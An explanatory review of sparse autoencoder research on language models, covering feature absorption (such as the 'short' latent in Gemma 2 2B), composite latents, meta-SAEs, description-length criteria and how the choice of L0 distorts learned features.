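An input to a TopK SAE with k = 2 might contain a parent feature, its child and an unrelated third feature, all of length one and at right angles to each other. With one latent per feature, the SAE has to leave one feature out, which gives a squared error of 1. With absorption, one latent covers both the parent and the child and another covers the third feature, so the error is 0. Absorption therefore improves reconstruction at the same L0, which moves the SAE up on a frontier plot rather than to the left.

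Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a BatchTopK SAE and twelve synthetic features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those, while the other ten features each occurred independently on 15%. An average input therefore contained 2.14 features, slightly more than the two latents the SAE could use. Absorption saves a latent on the 24% of inputs that contain both parent and child, so the average number of latents needed falls to 1.90. The trained SAE showed clear absorption. JumpReLU training rewards absorption more directly, since its loss penalises L0 itself.

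### "Short" in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word, a task for which they had complete labels. They showed the model a few example words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation on the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on these activations, then looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

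Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind. In one trained on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 matched the "starts with S" probe, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of relevant cases on which it fires), and 1 is perfect. The latent fired on most S words but not on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could name it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired instead.

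The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

To test whether the model used this contribution, the team ablated each latent in turn by setting it to zero. They measured how much this changed the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to its output so that the error wouldn't affect the result. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the gap by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

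The "short" latent, latent 1085, might have mattered for some reason other than spelling. To test this, the team removed the probe's "starts with S" direction from the latent and ablated what remained. This ablation no longer had the effect. The model was getting the S of "short" from the part of the latent along that direction, as absorption predicts.

### The absorption rate

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter:

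1. They found the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing. If allowing the classifier one more latent raised its F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as a main one too.
2. They collected the words on which all the main latents were silent but the full probe correctly recognised the letter. If there were more than 200, they used a random sample of 200.
3. For each word, they estimated the effect of ablating every active latent. They counted the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect led the next one by at least 1.0 and had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.

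The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words for which the probe correctly recognised the letter. If the probe recognises 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 100 of them, and 40 of those 100 pass the test in step 3, the rate is 4%. The team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples but reported that a range of values would work about as well. For example, the required lead could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0.

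Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, the ReLU SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the TopK SAEs they trained on the Llama model. This shows that absorption isn't limited to one design, but they tested too few SAEs that weren't JumpReLU to rank the designs.

Absorption was more common in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0, as the toy models suggest. But the letter latents of SAEs with a high L0 had good recall and poor precision, because they also fired on many words that start with other letters, so this pattern isn't a reason to simply raise L0. The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best setting differed between letters. None of the SAEs matched the linear probe. These results compare settings of the same design, so they don't show that a design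 with a better frontier has more absorption than its rivals at equal L0.

The measure also has a narrow scope. First letters are an unusual concept, because every word has exactly one and common words often have their own latents, which can absorb it. Results for first letters therefore don't show how often absorption affects concepts such as sentiment or deception. Ablation also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it answers, and changing the activation on the word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues expected absorption to continue in later layers but couldn't confirm it with ablation.

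Within its scope, the rate is probably too low. It counts a word only if the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent clearly dominates, so it misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. The team preferred a strict test because it wanted to show that absorption exists. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses a revised score that counts both.

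### Splitting and absorption

Chanin and colleagues treated absorption as a harmful form of feature splitting, but splitting can also be harmless. In a layer 0 SAE from Gemma Scope, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". A classifier that used both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than one that used either alone. A person who finds these two latents would interpret them correctly, and together they still cover words starting with either form of the letter. Whether one latent or two is more convenient depends on the purpose.

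Absorption would instead leave a latent for "starts with L, except in certain words", along with a latent for "lion" that also contains part of "starts with L". The first latent doesn't help a person guess the exceptions. The information about the letter is spread over latents that appear to be about lions, lemons and other unrelated things. This is why measuring the absorption rate starts with finding all of a letter's main latents. Otherwise, every capital "L" that the lowercase latent doesn't fire on would count as a missed case.

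### Why missed cases matter

Raters who judge a latent's interpretability from the texts on which it fires most strongly can spot false alarms but not missed cases, because they never see texts on which it doesn't fire. A latent that misses many cases could therefore still be rated highly.

The gap matters most when a latent is used as a detector. *Feature Hedging* (2025) gives the example of a latent for US cities that doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, a mistake that a user would notice. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction* imagines a latent for deception that works except when the deception concerns the year 2027. Users would rely on such a latent because nobody has a complete list of the model's deceptive outputs, so they couldn't check the latent against one.

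Absorption also makes it harder to control a model's output through SAE latents. If the latent for words starting with S is already at zero on "short", turning it off can't remove the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma named by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another. In the best SAEs the swap often worked, but it had full effect on some words and none on others. It also worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. Absorption could explain both results, although the experiment didn't isolate it from other causes.

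Absorption also complicates circuit analysis, which traces how a model computes an answer through a small set of interacting latents. An account of how Gemma names a word's first letter should need only one latent for S. With absorption, it also needs latent 1085 for "short" and a different latent for every other absorbed word. The account may become far longer than the computation it describes, and a researcher who examines only a few words won't know which latents are missing.

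### Absorption as an efficient code

In the toy case, absorption doesn't discard any information because, as *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction* observes, anyone who knows that "elephant" is active can infer "animal". One could therefore regard absorption as a sensible abbreviation, and even as useful evidence about how concepts relate. Chanin and colleagues suggested this use. An absorbed parent latent's encoder subtracts the child but its decoder doesn't, so a researcher could search for this mismatch to find which features are parents of which. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* specifies the weights to look for.

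Absorption helps the SAE at its training task by letting it describe activations with fewer latents, but it makes the SAE a less accurate description of the model's features. The linear probe detects "starts with S" in the activation on "short", and the ablations indicate that the model uses it, yet the SAE's S latent doesn't fire there. The pattern of absorption also varied widely between letters and between SAEs trained on the same model. It should be much more consistent if it simply reflected the model's hierarchy.

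Searching for hierarchy by looking for mismatches between encoder and decoder would also produce false positives. Chanin and colleagues noted that the two may differ for other reasons. Absorption can also occur when the child feature merely tends to accompany the parent, so a mismatch can't distinguish a hierarchy ("every dog is an animal") from a correlation ("dogs often appear with leashes").

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when a shared code is cheaper, though for a different effect that they also called absorption. In their model, the children disappear into the parent. Suppose a text mentions several fruits, and each fruit's direction is the sum of a common "fruit" direction and an individual part of length α. If n fruits are present, encoding them separately uses n latents and leaves no error, so it costs nλ, where λ is the penalty per active latent. A single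 "fruit" latent costs λ but loses the individual parts, which adds a squared error of nα². The single latent is cheaper when

λ > α² · n / (n − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and about 0.31 for five. Trained TopK SAEs switched codes close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, the balance between shared and individual directions varied across word families roughly as the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues had originally registered a different measure of this balance, which turned out to depend mostly on family size, but they settled on the new one before testing it on new families.

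The formula partly supports the idea that an efficient code reveals hierarchy. The families in the dictionary's structure seem to be real, because random groups of words didn't reproduce the main correlations. But the formula also depends on λ, which the researcher chooses. The same activations can yield separate latents for apple and banana at one value of λ and only a "fruit" latent at another.

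### Reducing absorption

An early remedy was to make the encoder and decoder use the same weights. A latent then can't subtract "short" when encoding an activation and ignore "short" when decoding it. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tying the weights removed absorption completely. When the features overlapped, the tied SAE still recovered them, but its reconstruction error was no longer zero.

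*Broken Latents*, a later post by the same researchers, reported that tied JumpReLU SAEs trained on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, still showed absorption or something like it. In toy experiments, a tied SAE with fewer latents than there are features could still mix a parent feature into its children's latents, which may explain this result. An additional training penalty separated them again. In one experiment, however, the SAE with this penalty failed to represent the parent at all, even though leaving that feature out increased squared error more than leaving out any other. The researchers had not got the penalty to work well on language models.

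Most work since then has built hierarchy into the SAE's structure. Matryoshka SAEs, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), train the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so the loss rises when a general latent fails to fire where it should. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a small SAE for general concepts and specialised SAEs for their refinements, with only a few of the specialised SAEs active on a given input. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) trained explicit pairs of parent and child latents and reported results competitive with the best existing SAEs on several benchmarks. *C²R* (2026) keeps an ordinary dictionary but adds a penalty for using latents inconsistently across inputs. It reported less absorption than BatchTopK and Matryoshka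 SAEs, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter model.

In the toy case, an SAE without absorption always does worse on the frontier, because the correct latents need an L0 of 0.30 and the absorbed ones need only 0.25. The reported disadvantage in language models is smaller than this might suggest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs as competitive and names extra computation as a drawback. The disadvantage may be small because absorption affects only some of a latent's firings, so removing it changes the average L0 very little. If so, an SAE with many gaps and one with few would look almost the same on a frontier plot.

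## Why can a sparser code merge independent concepts?

Absorption, as Chanin and colleagues described it, mainly affects a concept and a special case of it, such as "starts with S" and the word "short". Pressure for sparsity can also merge concepts when neither implies the other, which produces composite latents. For example, an SAE might learn one latent for blue squares and another for blue circles, but none that fires on everything blue.

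### Three colours and three shapes

Coloured shapes are the usual example. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) discussed how networks combine concepts, which inspired later experiments with colours and shapes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a version with three colours and three shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

Suppose every input has one of three colours (red, green or blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square or triangle), and all nine combinations are equally common. The language model represents each colour and each shape with its own direction of length one, and all six directions are at right angles to one another. Its activation for a blue square is the "blue" direction plus the "square" direction.

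An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, reconstructs every activation perfectly with two active latents. An SAE with nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair, does the same with one, so L0 falls from 2 to 1. Like the child latent in the absorption example, a composite latent has to fire at √2, so the L1 norm falls from 2 to about 1.41.

The "blue square" latent must fire on blue squares but not on blue circles, and a single ReLU unit can do this. Its encoder multiplies the amounts of "blue" and "square" in the activation by √2, adds them and subtracts √2. A blue square gives 2√2 − √2 = √2, a blue circle gives √2 − √2 = 0, and a red circle gives −√2, which ReLU turns into 0.

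Six latents can't cover nine pairs, so the fully composite solution becomes available only when the SAE is wider. The SAE doesn't have to switch all at once, however. Each row below describes an SAE with perfect reconstruction:

| Width | Latents | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | three colours, three shapes | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | the same six and "blue square" | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 8 | three blue shapes, red, green, three shapes | 1.67 | 1.80 |
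| 9 | nine colour-shape pairs | 1 | 1.41 |

The composite SAE keeps its advantage even when the SAEs being compared have equal width. An SAE with nine latents could use six for the separate concepts and leave three unused, but its L0 would still be 2, so it would rank below the composite SAE on a frontier plot.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts. Two attributes with 100 values each need 200 latents if each value has its own, or 10,000 if each combination does. Three such attributes need 300 or a million. A real SAE could hold only the most common combinations. At infinite width, merging ends in a dictionary with a direction for every activation.

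### Common pairs and rare features

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that composites might also take up latents that could otherwise represent rare features. He imagined an SAE with three latents and a model with three features, two common and one rare. The SAE could give each feature its own latent, or it could ignore the rare feature and use its latents for the first common feature alone, the second alone, and both together.

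The option with the lower loss depends on λ and on how often the features occur. If every feature has strength 1, the directions are at right angles and λ is 0.2, merging the common pair lowers the loss by about 0.107 each time the pair occurs, after allowing for shrinkage. Ignoring the rare feature raises the loss by 0.81 each time that feature occurs. Merging therefore gives the lower loss if the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as the rare feature.

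A wider SAE might still merge independent features. A composite latent adds two features in a fixed ratio, but the features can occur in different proportions, so the SAE could use its new latents for other ratios of the same pair.

Till used this argument to reinterpret feature splitting. In a narrow SAE, Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. In a wider one, they found separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the narrow SAE was summarising a larger set of finer features. Till thought the model might instead have one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and that the wider SAE might have learned more of their common combinations. Both accounts predict clusters of similar latents that become more specific with width, so finding such clusters doesn't show which account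 is right.

### The toy-model experiment

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on known features in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They trained a tiny network to compress four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, into two dimensions. Every input contained one x feature and one y feature, and the four possible pairs were equally common. The network stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, and y₁ and y₂ along a perpendicular line. They then trained SAEs on these two-dimensional activations.

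When the two features in each input had equal strength, the SAEs mostly learned pairs. Of the five SAEs trained at the main setting, only one found any separate features. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned pairs more cleanly at almost every learning rate and penalty. A few runs found separate features, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with pairs.

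Commenters objected that the SAE is trained only on the activations, which don't indicate the axes the experimenters had in mind. When the x and y features have equal strengths, every activation lies on one of the diagonals between the x and y directions, so the diagonals are a natural description of the data. Anders agreed that, in this case, the SAE wasn't really learning composed features.

The objection is weaker when the strengths vary independently, since the activations then fill the space between the diagonals. However, the L1 penalty still favours composites. If the strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, exact reconstruction has an average L1 of 1 along the feature directions and about 0.94 along the diagonals. Both reconstructions usually need two active latents, so the composites lower the L1 penalty, which is used as a proxy for L0, without lowering L0 itself.

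The team also trained SAEs on data in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature. More SAEs found the separate features, but many still didn't, and neither the learning rate nor the penalty reliably predicted which ones would succeed. The training objective probably didn't cause these failures, because with evenly spread feature strengths, separate latents would have an average L1 of about 0.63 on this data, against 0.77 for composites, and both would reconstruct it perfectly. Till suggested in a comment that SAEs with so few parameters might get stuck before reaching the best solution.

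The experiment also lets an SAE represent composites with unusually few latents. Two groups of two features form four pairs, so the SAE needs no more latents for the pairs than for the features. With larger groups, each pair becomes much rarer than the features in it, and Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the separate features. They were less sure about features that almost always occur together. The experiment shows that composites can arise in training, but gives little evidence of how common they are in language models.

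Till had proposed penalising similar decoder directions as a remedy. In the colour-shape example, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share "blue", whereas the separate latents are all at right angles. The penalty didn't help in the toy model, where the four diagonals are as far apart as the four features. A commenter on Till's post tried a similar penalty on a one-layer language model. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at almost the same L0, but this doesn't show whether the latents had become less composite.

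### Stitching narrow and wide autoencoders

Leask and colleagues looked for composites in real language models by comparing SAEs of different widths. They wanted to know whether any SAE finds canonical units, a set of latents that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no latent breaks down into simpler ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might reveal a set of true features.

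The team trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. It then inserted latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, a method it called stitching. A latent that lowers the narrow SAE's MSE adds information that SAE lacked, while one that raises the MSE probably duplicates information it already had.

Testing every combination would have taken too much computation, so the team classified latents by their decoder directions. It called a latent novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. This classification predicted well but not perfectly whether inserting the latent would help.

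Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the narrowest SAE, which had 768 latents. Adding these novel latents to the narrowest SAE reduced its MSE by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the narrowest SAE, whose MSE was 3.29 on inputs where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere. Some of the error in narrow SAEs therefore comes from missing features, not just from describing known features too coarsely.

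The reconstruction latents give more direct evidence about composites. Swapping groups of them for the matching latents in the narrower SAE almost always lowered L0. Most swaps raised MSE, although on average it fell slightly. Some of the wider SAE's latents closely matched several latents in the narrower one, as a "blue square" latent would match both "blue" and "square". Ordinary feature splitting starts from a single latent, so it wouldn't produce this pattern.

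By adding novel latents and then swapping the others, the team moved step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. The same procedure worked for two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, after the team lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4. Between GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, 94% of latents had a close match, so the differences between widths weren't mainly due to chance in training.

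### Autoencoders trained on decoder directions

To see whether individual latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. Each direction was one training example. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and described each direction as a sum of about four of them.

One latent in the first SAE fired on references to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents represented science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

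The team tested 1,000 latents by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, descriptions of each latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough resemblance would often have been enough to pick the right one.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. This supports the view that many latents in a wide SAE combine concepts for which a narrower SAE has separate latents.

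The meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. The remaining variation may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-SAE is also trained to be sparse, so it could merge concepts for the same reason as the first SAE, and its meta-latents may not be atomic either.

Einstein is also a less clear example of merging than a blue square. Being German and being a scientist vary independently across people, but they always go together in him. A model that stores facts about Einstein may well have a direction for him, which may overlap with "German" and "scientist" because he was both. Decomposing the latent shows that it has internal structure, but not that sparsity created the combination.

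Leask and colleagues concluded that no single SAE width is likely to give a unique and complete set of atomic latents, but they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, likewise took the fact that latents can be decomposed as a sign that the features SAEs learn can be somewhat arbitrary.

### Judging autoencoders by description length

L0 can favour composites because it counts only active latents. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes measuring description length instead, which is the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each input, which latents are active and how strongly. Among SAEs that meet the same limit on reconstruction error, the best by this measure is the one with the shortest total message.

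For an SAE with D latents, where each strength takes B bits, the cost per input is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Identifying each active latent takes more bits in a wider dictionary. A typical GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits for each latent's strength uses about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation values directly takes 5,376 bits at the same precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues reported 13,993 bits for an SAE with one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Their formula gives only about 2,006, since identifying the passage takes 1,999 bits and the strength takes 7. Both figures are higher than the typical SAE's, even though this SAE has an L0 of 1. The comparison slightly favours the typical SAE because it is the only one of the three methods that loses information.

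A test of the description-length criterion compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest and widest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits, and the least sparse learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This result is encouraging, although it rests on inspecting latents from one small dataset.

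They also worked out when adding a third latent for "A and B" shortens the description of two concepts A and B. If each concept occurs on 10% of inputs and the two are independent, sending each latent's state with its own efficient code takes 0.938 bits per input with two latents and 0.954 with three. If the concepts instead occur together on 5% of inputs, two latents still take 0.938 bits, but three take 0.859. The third latent lowers L0 in both cases, but it shortens the description only when the concepts are sufficiently correlated.

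The colour-shape example is harder for the criterion. Strengths never vary there, so a message only has to identify the active latents. Naming two out of six takes 2 × log₂ 6 ≈ 5.17 bits, while naming one out of nine takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. Coding each latent's state separately doesn't reverse the result:

| Code | Six separate latents | Nine composites |
|---|---|---|
| Name each active latent | 5.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
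| Code each latent's state separately | 5.51 bits | 4.53 bits |
| Use the known structure | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

The first two codes waste bits on the separate latents because they don't use the fact that every input has exactly one colour and one shape. A code that uses this fact can specify one of three colours and then one of three shapes, which takes 2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 3.17 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested a similar saving for hierarchies, in which the sender mentions "bird" only after "animal". For colours and shapes, however, the saving only means that the separate latents take the same number of bits as the merged ones.

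The size of the dictionary can break the tie. Nine composites need three more decoder directions than six separate latents, which take 16,128 bits in a model with 768 dimensions at 7 bits per number. With the structured code, separate latents therefore give the shorter total description at any amount of data. With the plain index code, composites save 2 bits per input, so they make up for their larger dictionary after 8,064 inputs. The GPT-2 SAEs in the stitching experiments were trained on 300 million tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition but observe that the bits it takes become negligible with enough data. In practice, separate latents give the shorter description only if the code uses the structure and the dictionary's size still counts.

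Separate latents take less human effort to interpret because there are fewer of them, and a person has to interpret every latent in the dictionary, however often it fires. They also handle new combinations better. If green triangles never occurred in training, an SAE with separate latents could still reconstruct one perfectly. An SAE with only the other eight composites, using the encoder described earlier, would have no active latents for that input and a squared error of 2.

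### When the combination is a real feature

All of this assumes that the model itself keeps colour and shape separate. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) explains why it might not. If a model represents a scene by adding up its features, a blue square beside a red circle has the same representation as a red square beside a blue circle. A model that has to tell these scenes apart must also record which colour belongs to which shape.

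One way to combine two concepts is to multiply their vectors, which gives every pair of features its own direction. A model with m features could have m² of these directions. "Blue square" would then be a feature of the model, and an SAE that had only "blue" and "square" would miss it. Wattenberg and Viégas called their argument conjectural and described mixed evidence on whether real networks combine concepts by multiplication. They also covered methods that wouldn't create a direction for every pair, such as moving one vector into a different part of the space before adding it to the other.

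A composite latent could therefore be an error of the SAE or a correct description of the model. L0 and MSE can't distinguish the two, but an experiment could in principle. If the latent's direction is just the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions, it adds nothing to the separate latents. If it has a further component, and removing that component changes what the model does with blue squares, the model probably uses the combination.

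The best unit may also depend on the task. In the colour-shape example, a separate "blue" latent detects everything blue perfectly, while a single "blue square" latent would catch only a third of the cases, for an F1 of 0.5. The scores reverse when the task is to detect blue squares.

Leask and colleagues recommended trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Among their GPT-2 SAEs, MSE fell with every increase in width, from 2.72 to 1.14, and L0 stayed near 43 from 3,072 latents upwards, so the widest SAEs did best on the frontier. But when the team used a single latent to classify text, the best width varied across the eight labelled datasets. They also removed the latents for one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts still worked. Scores on this test tended to fall as the SAEs became wider.

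## Can an autoencoder with the wrong features score better than one with the right ones?

An SAE with the wrong features can score better on synthetic data, where researchers know the true features and can build an SAE that contains exactly those. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared such an SAE with one trained in the usual way, with the same number of active latents. The trained SAE had a much lower reconstruction error, although its latents mixed separate features that tended to occur together or apart. This mixing happens when an SAE is limited to fewer active latents than the input has features.

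### Fifty features, eleven at a time

The synthetic activations had 100 dimensions and contained 50 features at right angles to one another. Each feature had a strength close to 1 when present. The most common feature appeared in about a third of inputs and the rarest in 5%. An average input contained about 11 features, a number that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso called the true L0. Random correlations made each feature more likely to appear with some of the others and less likely to appear with the rest.

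The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one for each feature, at three L0 values. With an L0 of 11, the latents matched the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others mixed features.

They then set the encoder and decoder directions of another SAE to the true features and also limited it to an L0 of 5. On 100,000 synthetic inputs, this ground-truth SAE had an MSE of 4.88, while the trained SAE with the mixed latents had 2.73. The higher error is about what one would expect, since the SAE can represent only five features of an input that contains 11, and each of the other six adds the square of its strength to the error. The total is a little below 6 because the SAE keeps the strongest features. The trained SAE leaves out less because each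 of its latents also adds small amounts of features that have no active latent of their own.

### Why mixing lowers the error

The paper's appendix gives an example with two features, A and B, each of strength 1, and an SAE that can use only one latent per input. The correct latent for A points along A alone, while a mixed latent points along 0.6A + 0.4B, rescaled to length 1.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Squared error, correct latent | Squared error, mixed latent |
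|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The correct latent reconstructs half of the non-empty inputs perfectly and misses B completely on the other half. The mixed latent is slightly wrong on all of them, but its squared error is lower overall because squaring gives more weight to one large error than to two small ones.

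In this example B never occurs without A, so the pair resembles the hierarchies that cause absorption. A second proof doesn't need this assumption and covers any number of features. It starts from the correct latents and tilts A's latent slightly towards B, by adding 0.1 of B and rescaling. The effect depends on the input:

- If both features are present but only A's latent fires, the squared error falls from 1 to about 0.80.
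- If A is present without B, the error rises from 0 to about 0.01.
- If both features are present and both latents fire, the error rises from 0 to about 0.02.

The tilt reduces the error on the first kind of input by at least ten times as much as it increases the error on either of the others. A smaller tilt makes this ratio larger, because the reduction shrinks in proportion to the tilt and the increase shrinks in proportion to its square. Some amount of mixing therefore lowers the average error however rare the first kind of input is, and gradient descent will move away from the correct latents even if it starts there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked this with five features and a true L0 of 2. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, its latents became mixtures.

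In that experiment, one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were independent of one another. The latents for those four all gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features. When the researchers made the correlation negative, the latents gained a negative component of the first feature instead.

The proof doesn't predict the negative components, since it favours adding B to A's latent whenever the SAE has no latent for B and the two features sometimes occur together. The difference may come from the SAE's constant offset, which the proof leaves out. An offset can add the average amount of B to every reconstruction. A's latent then only has to correct that average, upwards if B is more common than usual when A is present and downwards if it is less common.

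Negative components would matter in language models because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative "Harry Potter" component. Steering a model by adding such a latent's direction to an activation may produce a combination that never occurred in training. They suspected that this helps explain the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they didn't test it.

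### When too many latents are active

An L0 above the true one causes a different problem. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post about the same research, used 20 features, of which about five were present on an average input. At an L0 of 6, a few latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong. Unlike the errors at an L0 of 4, these didn't follow the correlations between features. They also mainly affected the latents for rare features, whereas a low L0 mainly damaged those for common features.

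The post attributes this to spare latents, which allow several solutions to reconstruct the input perfectly, so the correct one no longer has the lowest training loss on its own. Suppose each input contains either A or B, and the SAE may use two latents. One could point along A − ½B and the other along B − ½A. Firing the first at 4/3 and the second at 2/3 gives exactly A, and swapping the strengths gives B. Any other fraction between 0 and 1 would also give zero error, with the strengths adjusted to match.

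Starting training with L0 too high seems to do less lasting harm than starting with it too low. In the model with a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE whose L0 fell gradually from 20 to 11 and another whose L0 rose from 2 to 11. The first learned the correct features, but the second still had many wrong latents at the end, probably because training at low L0 had pushed them into a solution that gradient descent couldn't easily leave.

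The post also describes a remedy that doesn't require knowing the correct L0. A single SAE is trained on the sum of two reconstruction losses, one using an L0 of 4 and the other an L0 of 8. With equal weights, some mixing remained. When the second loss was weighted 20 times as heavily as the first, the SAE recovered all the features.

### What follows for frontier plots

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted reconstruction against sparsity for trained SAEs and for the ground-truth SAE. Below an L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower reconstruction error, even at an L0 of 1, where their latents had almost no relation to the true features. A researcher whose new training method found the true features perfectly would therefore see it score worse in that range, and might abandon it.

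A companion post, *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, rejects two assumptions behind such plots. The first is that, at a given L0, the SAE with the better reconstruction is the better SAE. The second is that the choice of L0 is arbitrary as long as it is fairly low. In the toy model, lowering L0 changes the latents' directions, whereas if the second assumption were right, it would only reduce the number of latents used on each input.

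The comparison between two designs therefore depends on the L0 at which it is made. Suppose activations at some layer contain about 200 features each. A design that scores better at an L0 of 50 may have found better latents, or it may only have found mixtures of features that reduce reconstruction error more, and the plot can't show which. In the toy model, this problem disappears at the true L0, where the trained SAE and the ground-truth SAE have the same latents.

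The ground-truth SAE is also only partly correct at an L0 of 5. Its directions are right, but its active latents leave out more than half of the features in a typical input. Published frontier plots compare two trained designs, both of which would mix features if L0 were too low. The experiment shows that the score can favour wrong latents, but not that it did so in any particular comparison, such as one between Gated and TopK SAEs.

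### Finding the right L0

In a language model, nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require the true features. The first version of their paper, from August 2025, projected activations onto the SAE's decoder directions. Latents that contain bits of many features should respond to almost any activation, positively or negatively, so the projections should be more widely spread. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning uses a simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

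c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents i and j

If mixing adds the same feature to many latents, their directions become more alike. Two latents that would otherwise be at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0.09 if each contains 0.3 of a shared feature. In the toy model, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. JumpReLU training also tended to settle near an L0 of 11 across a wide range of penalties.

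The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. They compared c_dec with the results of k-sparse probing on more than 100 classification tasks. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best at about the same L0.

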